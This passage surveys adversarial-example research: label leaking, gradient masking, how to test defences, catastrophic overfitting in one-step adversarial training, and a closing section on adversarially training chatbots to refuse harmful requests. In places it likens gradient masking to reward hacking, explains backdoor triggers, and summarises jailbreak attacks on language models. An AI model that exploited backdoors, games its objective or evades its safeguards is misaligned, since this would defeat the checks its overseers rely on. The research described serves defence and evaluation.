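They called this label leaking. FGSM uses the true label to decide which way to push each pixel, and a single step makes a simple, predictable pattern. A network that sees many such patterns in training can learn to recognise the one that pushes an image away from *husky*, and answer "husky". By their definition, a label has leaked if the network correctly classifies an adversarial example built with the true label but misclassifies one built without it. The original MNIST network from 2014 also leaked, but only 79 labels in 10,000 at ε = 0.3, so few that the errors the attack caused hid the leak.

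The remedy is to use attacks that don't use the true label. Under the least-likely-class attack, accuracy stayed between 72.0% and 73.4%, below the clean 77.3%. Iterated attacks also removed the effect, presumably because their patterns are more varied. For training, steps towards a random or least likely class worked much better than steps away from the *predicted* class, even though none of these use the true label. Networks trained on steps away from the predicted class scored only 40.0% to 43.2% under FGSM, compared with 36.7% to 40.7% for networks with no adversarial training.

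Na, Ko and Mukhopadhyay (2017), in *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding*, gave a rival account, arguing that label leaking is a natural result of one-step adversarial training. Their evidence was a 110-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 using only least-likely-class steps, so the true label was never used to make the adversarial examples in training. The network still scored 95.2% under FGSM at ε = 16, against 92.3% on clean images.

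Their explanation is that the loss is curved. In a smaller network trained the same way, they compared the gradient at a clean image with the gradient at its FGSM version. For ε between about 1 and 3, the two gradients were slightly negatively correlated. Moving past the FGSM image in the original direction therefore lowers the loss, so a step meant to push the image away from its true class pushes it towards that class.

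This is good evidence that a network can show the effect without training on attacks that use the true label. But the FGSM attack used for testing did use the true label, and under the label-free attack the same network scored 90.7%, below its clean accuracy, so label information still has to enter the image. Both accounts are probably partly right. The test attack supplies that information, and a curved loss can make it help the network classify the image correctly even if the network never learned to read the pattern.

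### Gradient masking

Gradient masking is the better explanation for the ImageNet failure in the table above. It occurs when a model's gradient no longer points to harmful perturbations, although these still exist. Label leaking can't explain the failure, because neither the training attack nor the strongest test attack used the true label. Label leaking is a flaw in the attack, whose perturbations reveal the true label, so computing them without that label fixes the problem. This doesn't fix gradient masking, which is a property of the model and can cause any gradient-based attack to miss harmful perturbations, whatever label the attack uses.

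Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, showed why one-step training invites it. If the attack in the min-max problem is a single step, a flexible network can reach a low training loss in two very different ways:

- No permitted perturbation does much harm. This is the intended solution.
- Harmful perturbations exist, but the loss curves so sharply near each image that the one-step attack misses them.

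Becoming robust and making the attack weak can give the same low loss on the training attack, so the objective does not favour robustness. No single weight update is designed to weaken the attack, but training can still settle on weights for which the attack is weak. Tramèr and colleagues compared this to reward hacking, where a system scores well on its stated objective in a way that defeats the purpose.

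They then examined the one-step-trained Inception v3 from the ImageNet experiment. The one-step attack achieved about 19% of the loss of an iterated attack on an ordinary Inception v3, but only 7% on the one-step-trained network. The gradients of the one-step-trained network were larger on average (0.17 compared with 0.10), so the loss hadn't gone flat, but they pointed in a poor direction for increasing it.

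The simplest diagnostic compares attacks from different sources. An attacker who uses a network's own gradients should do better than one who borrows another network's. For the ordinary Inception v3 this held: it misclassified 69.6% of one-step examples computed on itself and 43.8% of those computed on Inception v4, a related but different network. The one-step-trained version misclassified only 26.6% of its own examples but 36.3% of those from Inception v4. Since it got 22.0% of clean images wrong anyway, the white-box attack had achieved almost nothing. (The 2014 maxout network had shown a smaller gap in the same direction.)

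One-step training made the attack itself worse. If the network had just memorised its own attacks, examples computed on it should still have fooled other networks as often as examples computed elsewhere. But Inception v4 misclassified only 31.1% of them, compared with 39.2% of the examples computed on an ordinary Inception v3.

### Random steps and borrowed examples

If the gradient is misleading only very close to the image, an attacker can move away before computing it. Tramèr and colleagues' R+FGSM spends part of the budget, α, on a random sign step and the rest on a gradient step:

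$$x' = x + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\mathcal{N}(0, I)), \qquad x^{\mathrm{adv}} = x' + (\varepsilon - \alpha)\cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_{x'} J(\theta, x', y)\right)$$

R+FGSM still needs only one gradient, and the total change never exceeds ε. With ε = 16/256, α = ε/2 and the least likely class as the target, it raised the error of the one-step-trained Inception v3 from 26.6% to 64.8%. An attack with two gradient steps raised it to only 58.3%, so for this network a random first step was better than one along the gradient. R+FGSM also caused more errors than the plain one-step attack on ordinary networks. On the ordinary Inception v3, the error rates were 80.0% and 69.6%, respectively.

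Training on R+FGSM didn't solve the problem. A small MNIST network trained this way correctly classified over 90% of R+FGSM examples but only 18.0% of 20-step PGD examples. Later researchers made random starts work much better in one-step training, but then ran into catastrophic overfitting, a sudden loss of robustness to multi-step attacks.

For each batch, ensemble adversarial training randomly picks either the current network or one of a few fixed, pretrained networks, and uses it to compute the adversarial examples. Changing the current network's weights can't weaken examples computed on another network, so masking the current network's gradient is less effective at lowering the training loss.

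For Inception ResNet v2, another large classifier, the highest error under any of 20 transferred attacks fell from 34.5% with ordinary one-step training to 27.0%, while clean error rose only from 19.8% to 20.2%. The network won the first round of a 2017 competition in which defences faced attacks submitted by other teams. The method defends against attackers who can't see the network, but networks trained this way remained about as vulnerable as before to white-box attacks that were iterated or began with a random step.

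### Better transfer attacks

That defence succeeded partly because iterated attacks transferred badly at the time. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, a second Inception v3 misclassified 56% of the FGSM examples that had fooled the first, but only 13% of the iterated least-likely-class examples, probably because many small steps exploit quirks of one set of weights. Three changes to the iterated step improve transfer. Momentum adds a decaying sum of earlier gradients to the current one and steps along the sign of the total, which reduces the effect of any one odd gradient. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017) used it to raise the success rate of examples transferred from Inception v3 to Inception v4 from 22.8% to 48.8%, compared with 28.2% for FGSM. Input diversity computes each gradient on a randomly resized and padded copy of the image,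 and translation invariance blurs the gradient, which approximates averaging it over shifted copies. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) compared all of these using examples computed on a ResNet-50 with ε = 16/255. Average success over 13 models, including the ResNet-50 itself, was 30.3% for FGSM, 27.7% for the plain iterated attack and 38.3% with momentum. Adding input diversity to momentum raised the average to 49.6%. Adding translation invariance instead raised it only to 38.8%, but increased success against DiffPure, a defence that cleans images with a generative model, from 13.3% to 32.3%. The best newer method tested averaged 91.2%.

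FGSM also works on networks that choose actions. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) attacked networks trained by reinforcement learning to play Atari games. A game frame has no true label, so they computed the loss against the action the network rated highest. They measured the effect on the average game score, which fell sharply. Perturbations computed on separately trained networks also lowered it. Later attacks exploited the way a game unfolds over time. *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017) perturbed only the frames where a wrong action would do the most harm. *Adversarial Policies* (2019) trained an opponent whose behavior caused the victim network to act badly, without perturbing the observations directly.

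### How to test a defence

By 2018, most researchers were testing defences with iterated attacks, but many defences still only looked robust. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at one leading conference. Seven relied on gradient masking, and the researchers broke six of those completely and one partly. They listed five warning signs:

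- One-step attacks succeed more often than iterated ones.
- Black-box attacks, such as transfer attacks, succeed more often than white-box ones.
- An attack with an unlimited budget still fails on some images.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
- A larger budget doesn't make the attack succeed more often.

The one-step-trained Inception v3 clearly shows the second sign. It also shows the fifth, since its accuracy under the one-step attack was 73.5% at ε = 2 and 73.9% at ε = 16. But the undefended network's accuracy also barely changed (30.8% and 29.5%), so the fifth sign can simply mean that the attack is weak.

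One of the broken defences, thermometer encoding, was based directly on the linearity explanation. It replaces each pixel's brightness with a row of yes-or-no thresholds, so that the network can't respond linearly to small changes. Its designers reported 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031 when they combined it with adversarial training. Adversarial examples transferred from another network cut this to 67%, the second warning sign. Athalye and colleagues then kept the thresholds when computing the network's output, but replaced them with smooth ramps when computing the gradient. Accuracy fell to 30%, because the added nonlinearity had hidden the gradient without removing the adversarial examples. PGD training without the encoding does much better, at roughly 50%.

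Another defence, stochastic activation pruning, randomly switches off units in the network. Its designers had tested it only with a single gradient step. When Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over ten random draws at each step of an iterated attack, accuracy fell to 0%. They couldn't reduce the claimed robustness of PGD training, one of the two defences that didn't rely on masking.

Even PGD can fail if the tester chooses the wrong settings. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, identified two causes. One is the fixed step size. The other is the usual cross-entropy loss, whose gradient shrinks to zero when a network is extremely confident. (Multiplying all of a network's class scores by 1,000 doesn't change a single prediction, but it can leave PGD with no gradient to follow.)

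AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of PGD that reduce the step size when progress stalls, and one of these uses a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the model's scores. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that causes an error. The fourth, Square Attack, doesn't use gradients, so gradient masking doesn't affect it. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. If two attacks each succeed on a different 30% of images, the robust accuracy is 40%, whereas using only one of them would give 70%.

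Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on over 50 models from 35 papers. In all but two cases, it found lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models the difference was more than ten points.

AutoAttack is still the usual test in 2026. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) calls it the de facto standard, and it produces the scores on RobustBench, the main public leaderboard for robust models. Some researchers shorten it to save computation. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) drops the FAB attack and cuts the number of steps from 100 to 40, which makes its accuracies about 0.5% higher than the leaderboard's. That error is small if every model in a comparison is tested the same way.

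Other checks test for masking directly. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) compares PGD with an attack that estimates gradients from the model's outputs alone. This attack was weaker than PGD for all but one type of model, and the paper concludes that the exception masks its gradients. Transfer attacks can also test for masking, but *The Scissors Effect* (2026) finds that leaving input diversity on by default can make attacks computed on robust networks look weaker than they are. *Adversarial Frontiers* also criticises testing at a single ε, where a failed attack can be mistaken for a robust model, and favours measuring accuracy across a range of ε values.

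Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test, and a fixed set of attacks can't anticipate every defence. Athalye and colleagues advised finishing with an adaptive attack, designed after the defence is complete and with full knowledge of how it works.

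## One-step adversarial training and its sudden collapse

PGD training is slow. Ordinary training takes one forward and backward pass per batch, but PGD training with a seven-step attack takes eight, seven to build the perturbations and one to update the weights. In *Fast Is Better than Free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) ran the CIFAR-10 code of Mądry and colleagues on their own hardware, and training took 4,966 minutes, or about 83 hours.

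"Free" adversarial training, which Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues proposed in 2019, generates the attack with almost no extra computation, because a single backward pass can produce gradients for both the weights and the pixels. The method uses the first to update the weights and the second to move the perturbation by a sign step of size ε. It repeats this on the same batch, eight times in the CIFAR-10 version, and goes through the data an eighth as often to compensate. Training still took 674 minutes on the same hardware.

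Free training also carries the perturbation over from one batch to the next, so each new batch starts with a perturbation computed for different images. Wong and colleagues saw little reason for that to be a good starting point and suspected that the starting perturbation only had to be nonzero.

### A random start

Their own method treats each batch as follows:

1. Change every pixel by a random amount between −ε and ε.
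2. Compute the gradient at the changed image and move every pixel by α along its sign.
3. Clip the total change to between −ε and ε.
4. Update the weights on the result.

This takes two backward passes, so an epoch (one pass through the training data) requires about as much computation as two ordinary epochs. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for ε = 8/255, tested with 50-step PGD from ten random starts. Every method in it uses the same techniques for speeding up training.

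| Training attack | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step of 8/255, zero start | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12.4 |
| One step of 8/255, start from previous batch | 86.02% | 42.37% | 12.2 |
| One step of 8/255, random start | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12.3 |
| One step of 10/255, random start | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.2 |
| One step of 16/255, random start | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12.1 |
| Free, eight repeats | 78.38% | 46.18% | 20.9 |
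| Seven-step PGD | 82.46% | 50.69% | 68.8 |

The random start accounts for the entire increase from 0% to 44% and adds no training time. Wong and colleagues described the result as equal to PGD training, but this is true only in comparison with the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues had reported for a different network under a weaker test. The best one-step run is 4.6 points behind PGD training with the same network and schedule.

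Wong and colleagues sped up training with two techniques borrowed from a fast-training competition: a learning rate that rises and falls once over a short run, and half-precision arithmetic. With these, PGD training reached 45% robust accuracy in 17.5 minutes, free training in 17.4 and the one-step method in 6.3. The faster techniques and the change of network therefore account for a factor of about 280 in the drop from 83 hours to 6 minutes, and replacing PGD with a single step accounts for a factor of 2.8.

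R+FGSM also had a random first step, but training with it had failed. Wong and colleagues found that models trained with it on MNIST at ε = 0.3 averaged 34.6% robust accuracy over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 36 points. Choosing the starting perturbation uniformly from the full allowed range raised the average to 72.9%. Taking a full-sized gradient step as well raised it to 86.2%, with a standard deviation below one point.

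### Catastrophic overfitting

The networks that scored 0% had been fairly robust earlier in training. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) followed a run of plain FGSM training at ε = 8/255. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Until then, the average loss under PGD had been at most 5% above the loss under FGSM.

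Wong and colleagues named this event catastrophic overfitting. It leaves the network with masked gradients, but the robustness before the collapse can be real. Exact verification proved that a small MNIST network, given one-step training with a random start, correctly classified 96.8% of test images under every perturbation up to ε = 0.1, compared with 96.7% for PGD training.

A five-step PGD attack on one training batch per epoch is enough to detect the collapse. Stopping training at that point and keeping the earlier weights kept the zero-start network in the table from losing its robustness, but it reached only 38.86% robust and 71.14% clean accuracy because its training ended early.

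Wong and colleagues attributed the collapse to a lack of variety in the training perturbations. When FGSM starts from the original image, it changes nearly every pixel by exactly +ε or −ε, so the network may become robust only to changes of that size. As evidence, they found that PGD perturbations against a collapsed network often had values between −ε and +ε, while those against a network that had not collapsed were mostly at these limits.

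Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested whether the lack of in-between values in the perturbations causes the collapse. They ran ten-step PGD, then pushed every pixel's change out to +ε or −ε before training on the resulting images. The network still reached 50.64% robust accuracy, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD training, so the lack of in-between values can't be the cause.

They proposed that a random start helps because it shortens the perturbation. If the start has moved a pixel one way and the gradient step moves it back, the pixel ends up short of the limit. For an image with d values, the root-mean-square length of the perturbation is

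$$\sqrt{d}\,\sqrt{-\frac{\alpha^3}{6\varepsilon}+\frac{\alpha^2}{2}+\frac{\varepsilon^2}{3}}$$

With α = 1.25ε, the second root is about 0.89ε, or 7.1/255 for ε = 8/255. Plain FGSM with a step of about 7/255 gives a perturbation of the same length. The error of a linear approximation grows roughly with the square of the length, so going from 8 to 7.1 cuts it by about a fifth. (With α = 2ε, every pixel reaches the limit wherever it started, which is why the collapse at 16/255 fits both explanations.)

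If the length of the perturbation is what matters, plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 should do as well as FGSM with a random start. With early stopping, it reached 45.35% robust accuracy, compared with 45.60% for the random start and 36.35% for plain FGSM with the full step. The random start also didn't prevent collapse at larger ε. It raised the largest workable ε on CIFAR-10 from 6/255 to 9/255, but robust accuracy was zero again at 10/255.

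### Keeping the loss linear

To measure how linear the loss is near an image, Andriushchenko and Flammarion defined gradient alignment as the average cosine between the gradient at the image and the gradient at a random point within the budget:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\cos\left(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y),\ \nabla_x J(\theta, x+\eta, y)\right)\right]$$

A value of 1 means that the gradients at the two points have the same direction, and a value near 0 means that they are nearly at right angles. During the collapse, the value fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within one epoch.

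They traced the cause in a tiny network with one layer of four filters, which collapsed in the same way. One filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplified pixel-level noise, so a small random change to the input switched on many units and changed the gradient's direction. Setting that filter to zero brought gradient alignment back up from 0.08 to 0.71. In deep networks, they found no single filter responsible for the collapse.

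Their remedy, GradAlign, adds a multiple of one minus the gradient alignment to the training loss. It prevented collapse in their CIFAR-10 runs even at ε = 32/255. But minimising this term requires differentiating a gradient, which made training about three times slower than plain FGSM training and removed much of the speed advantage over PGD.

Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation*, found a way to avoid collapse with less computation. They added random noise of up to 3ε to each image, treated the noisy image as the original, and took a full FGSM step from there. At ε = 16/255, this kept 29.4% accuracy under PGD, compared with 0% for random-start training and 27.0% for GradAlign. The noise doesn't shorten the adversarial step, so a shorter perturbation can't be the only way to avoid collapse. It did keep gradient alignment high, which supports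 the broader claim that one-step training works as long as the loss stays nearly linear.

N-FGSM, also from 2022, is similar. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) describes it as enlarging the random start and leaving out the final clipping, so training images can lie outside the budget used for testing.

Prior-guided methods instead aim to improve the attack's starting point. You and Lee (2025) explain in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* that FGSM-PGI stores the perturbations from earlier epochs and starts the next attack from them. In effect, this spreads a multi-step attack over many epochs, but it requires storing perturbations for the training set.

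### Weight drift or a hidden trigger?

Low linearity describes the collapsed network but doesn't explain why training goes there. Two papers from 2026 offer different answers.

In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) retrained a network with plain FGSM at ε = 8/255 and saved its weights and a running average of them every 100 batches. Between two successive checkpoints, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The averaged weights kept 44–46% robust accuracy throughout. Finer measurements showed a brief warning sign in the 200 to 300 batches before the collapse, when the cosine between the training attack and a PGD attack fell from 0.79 to 0.32.

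Pan then interpolated in a straight line from the averaged weights to the current ones, recomputing the attack at each point. On the paths that ended after the collapse, robust accuracy lost 69–77% of its value, while the training loss changed by no more than 7.5%. Pan concludes that the training loss barely pulls the weights back, so they drift with the random noise of the updates.

The proposed remedy is to reset the weights to their running average whenever robust accuracy on held-out images falls more than eight points below its best. Pan tried this on a more elaborate one-step method that penalises differences between the outputs for clean and attacked images. Two of four runs collapsed without the reset, and none of four collapsed with it. This result is encouraging, but the sample is very small.

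The reset failed on plain FGSM training, where it ended at 38.34% under AutoAttack, about what the averaged weights achieve without the reset. Pan attributes this to a persistent bias in the drift, which eventually shifts the average too. But a persistent bias means something is pushing the weights, so random drift can't be the full explanation for plain FGSM training, the method on which Pan measured the drift.

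A hidden trigger could set off the collapse. In a backdoor attack, someone plants a pattern in the training data so that the model gives a chosen answer whenever the pattern appears. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, argue that FGSM creates such patterns by accident. On this view, the perturbations for each class share a component that the network learns to use to predict the label, much as in label leaking.

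To test this, they kept a running average of the perturbations for each class and penalised new perturbations for resembling it. At ε = 16/255 on CIFAR-10, random-start training ended with 0% accuracy under 50-step PGD without the penalty and 21% with it. The penalty also prevented collapse on a second dataset and a second network. This suggests that a trigger is involved, but the penalty also makes the perturbations more varied, which might help even without a trigger. They also found that perturbations from a healthy network differed clearly between classes, while those from a collapsed one overlapped almost completely, which fits the trigger explanation less well. Zhao and colleagues reply that the trigger is only a weak part of the perturbation.

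Learning a trigger should lower the training loss, while drift should leave it about the same. Collapsed networks do often classify attacked images better than clean ones (87.8% against 74.4% in Niu and colleagues' plain FGSM runs at 16/255), which is hard to explain unless they use information in the perturbation. But Pan found no lower loss at the collapsed end of the path. That measurement may understate the change, because Pan's training used label smoothing, which makes the target labels less certain. With Pan's setting and ten classes, the smoothed loss can't fall below about 1.4 even for ideal predictions, so a drop of a few percent could be a sizeable part of the reduction still possible.

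They also disagree about how widely the damage is spread through the network. Zhao and colleagues found unusually large weights in collapsed networks, and penalizing these outliers kept all three of their runs stable at 16/255. (GradAlign collapsed in all three runs of the same comparison, so its protection seems to depend on the training settings.) Pan found that the change was widespread. Restoring the fifth of the weight tensors that accounted for most of the change raised robust accuracy only from 4.3% to 13.3%. It was 40.9% before the collapse. Pan worked at 8/255 and Zhao and colleagues mainly at 16/255, so both could be right about their own networks. Drift seems to better explain why averaging the weights helps, and a trigger seems to better explain the high FGSM accuracy.

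Teymourian and colleagues propose a new version of Wong's idea of too little variety, which they call epsilon overfitting. Their collapsed network, trained at 8/255, did badly against FGSM at 2/255 but well at 6/255, as if it had learned particular step sizes. The PGD experiment in which every pixel moved to its limit also used a fixed size and didn't collapse, so a fixed size can only be harmful when combined with a crude one-step direction. Teymourian's method, SORA, varies the step for each pixel and shortens it where the loss is curved.

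Input gradients can also give early warning of the collapse with little extra computation. One-step training already computes one gradient to build the attack and another to update the weights, and extending the second computation back to the pixels lets the two be compared. In one run, their similarity began to fall about 50 batches before FGSM and PGD accuracy visibly separated.

### How one-step training compares now

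For *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) reimplemented over twenty methods and used each to train the same networks for 100 epochs, without extra data. The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack, averaged over three runs. CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet are harder datasets with 100 and 200 classes. LIET, which Pan co-developed, tries to remove label information from the attack.

| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | Minutes (CIFAR-10) |
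|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 37.28% | 16.62% | 14.87% | 33 |
| Random start | 43.09% | 21.42% | 16.33% | 32 |
| N-FGSM | 47.77% | 24.86% | 18.79% | 32 |
| GradAlign | 47.99% | 25.37% | 17.87% | 94 |
| FGSM-PGI | 49.89% | 26.29% | 19.55% | 44 |
| LIET | 49.99% | 26.64% | 19.88% | 43 |
| PGD with weight averaging | 50.49% | 26.90% | 19.77% | 117 |

The best one-step methods come within about half a percentage point of PGD in well under half the time. This comparison uses PGD with weight averaging, in the last row, because the one-step methods also use averaging. The benchmark also lists PGD without averaging, at 44.33% on CIFAR-10, but comparing against that result would make one-step training look clearly superior. Pan's method with the reset later scored 50.45%, 27.15% and 20.47% on the three datasets, level with PGD on the first and slightly ahead on the other two, in about half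 of PGD's training time.

These scores partly hide collapse because Pan and Yao keep the checkpoint with the best PGD accuracy on held-out images. That is why plain FGSM scores 37% instead of zero. Even with this selection, random-start training on CIFAR-10 had a standard deviation of 5.3 points between runs.

Results at 8/255 on familiar datasets don't always carry over to larger perturbations or other datasets. At 16/255, Niu and colleagues' noise method reached 21.2% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 25.5% for PGD. On PathMNIST, a set of medical tissue images, Teymourian and colleagues measured 1.9% for N-FGSM and 35.5% for SORA.

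FGSM-PGI also needs a lot of memory, 18.6 gigabytes on Tiny-ImageNet compared with 4.6 for N-FGSM.

### Training without labels, and on text

Adversarial training also developed in a direction where robustness to attack wasn't the main aim. Virtual adversarial training, from Miyato, Maeda and colleagues, replaces the true label with the model's own prediction, so it can learn from unlabelled data. It adds this term to the ordinary loss on labelled examples:

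$$\max_{\lVert r\rVert_2 \le \varepsilon} \mathrm{KL}\left(p(\cdot \mid x, \hat\theta)\ \big\|\ p(\cdot \mid x+r, \theta)\right)$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, and the update treats the current weights θ̂ as fixed. The term is small when no short perturbation changes the prediction much. An FGSM-style step from x is impossible because the divergence is at its minimum of zero there, so its gradient is also zero. The method instead takes the gradient at a tiny random displacement from x, which approximates the direction in which the prediction changes fastest, and rescales it to length ε.

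Words are discrete, so you can't change one by a small ε. In *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016) instead perturbed word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside a network. They normalised the embeddings so that the network couldn't make the perturbation irrelevant by enlarging them. On IMDB film reviews, error fell from 7.39% to 6.21% with adversarial training and to 5.91% with virtual adversarial training.

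FreeLB (2019) applied the approach to pretrained language models, borrowing from free training. It takes several gradient steps on the embeddings and combines the weight gradients from those steps into a single update. This raised the average score of BERT, an early language model from Google, on the GLUE language tests from 78.3 to 79.4.

With chatbots, robustness became the aim again. Researchers now perturb the embeddings of harmful requests to push the model towards complying, and train it to refuse anyway. This takes far less computation than searching for words that break the model. But real attackers have to use words, and a model trained on embeddings alone remains vulnerable to some of their attacks. *MixAT* (2025) combines the two kinds of attack in training. With it, at least one of several attacks succeeded on fewer than 20% of harmful requests, compared with over 50% for earlier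 defences.
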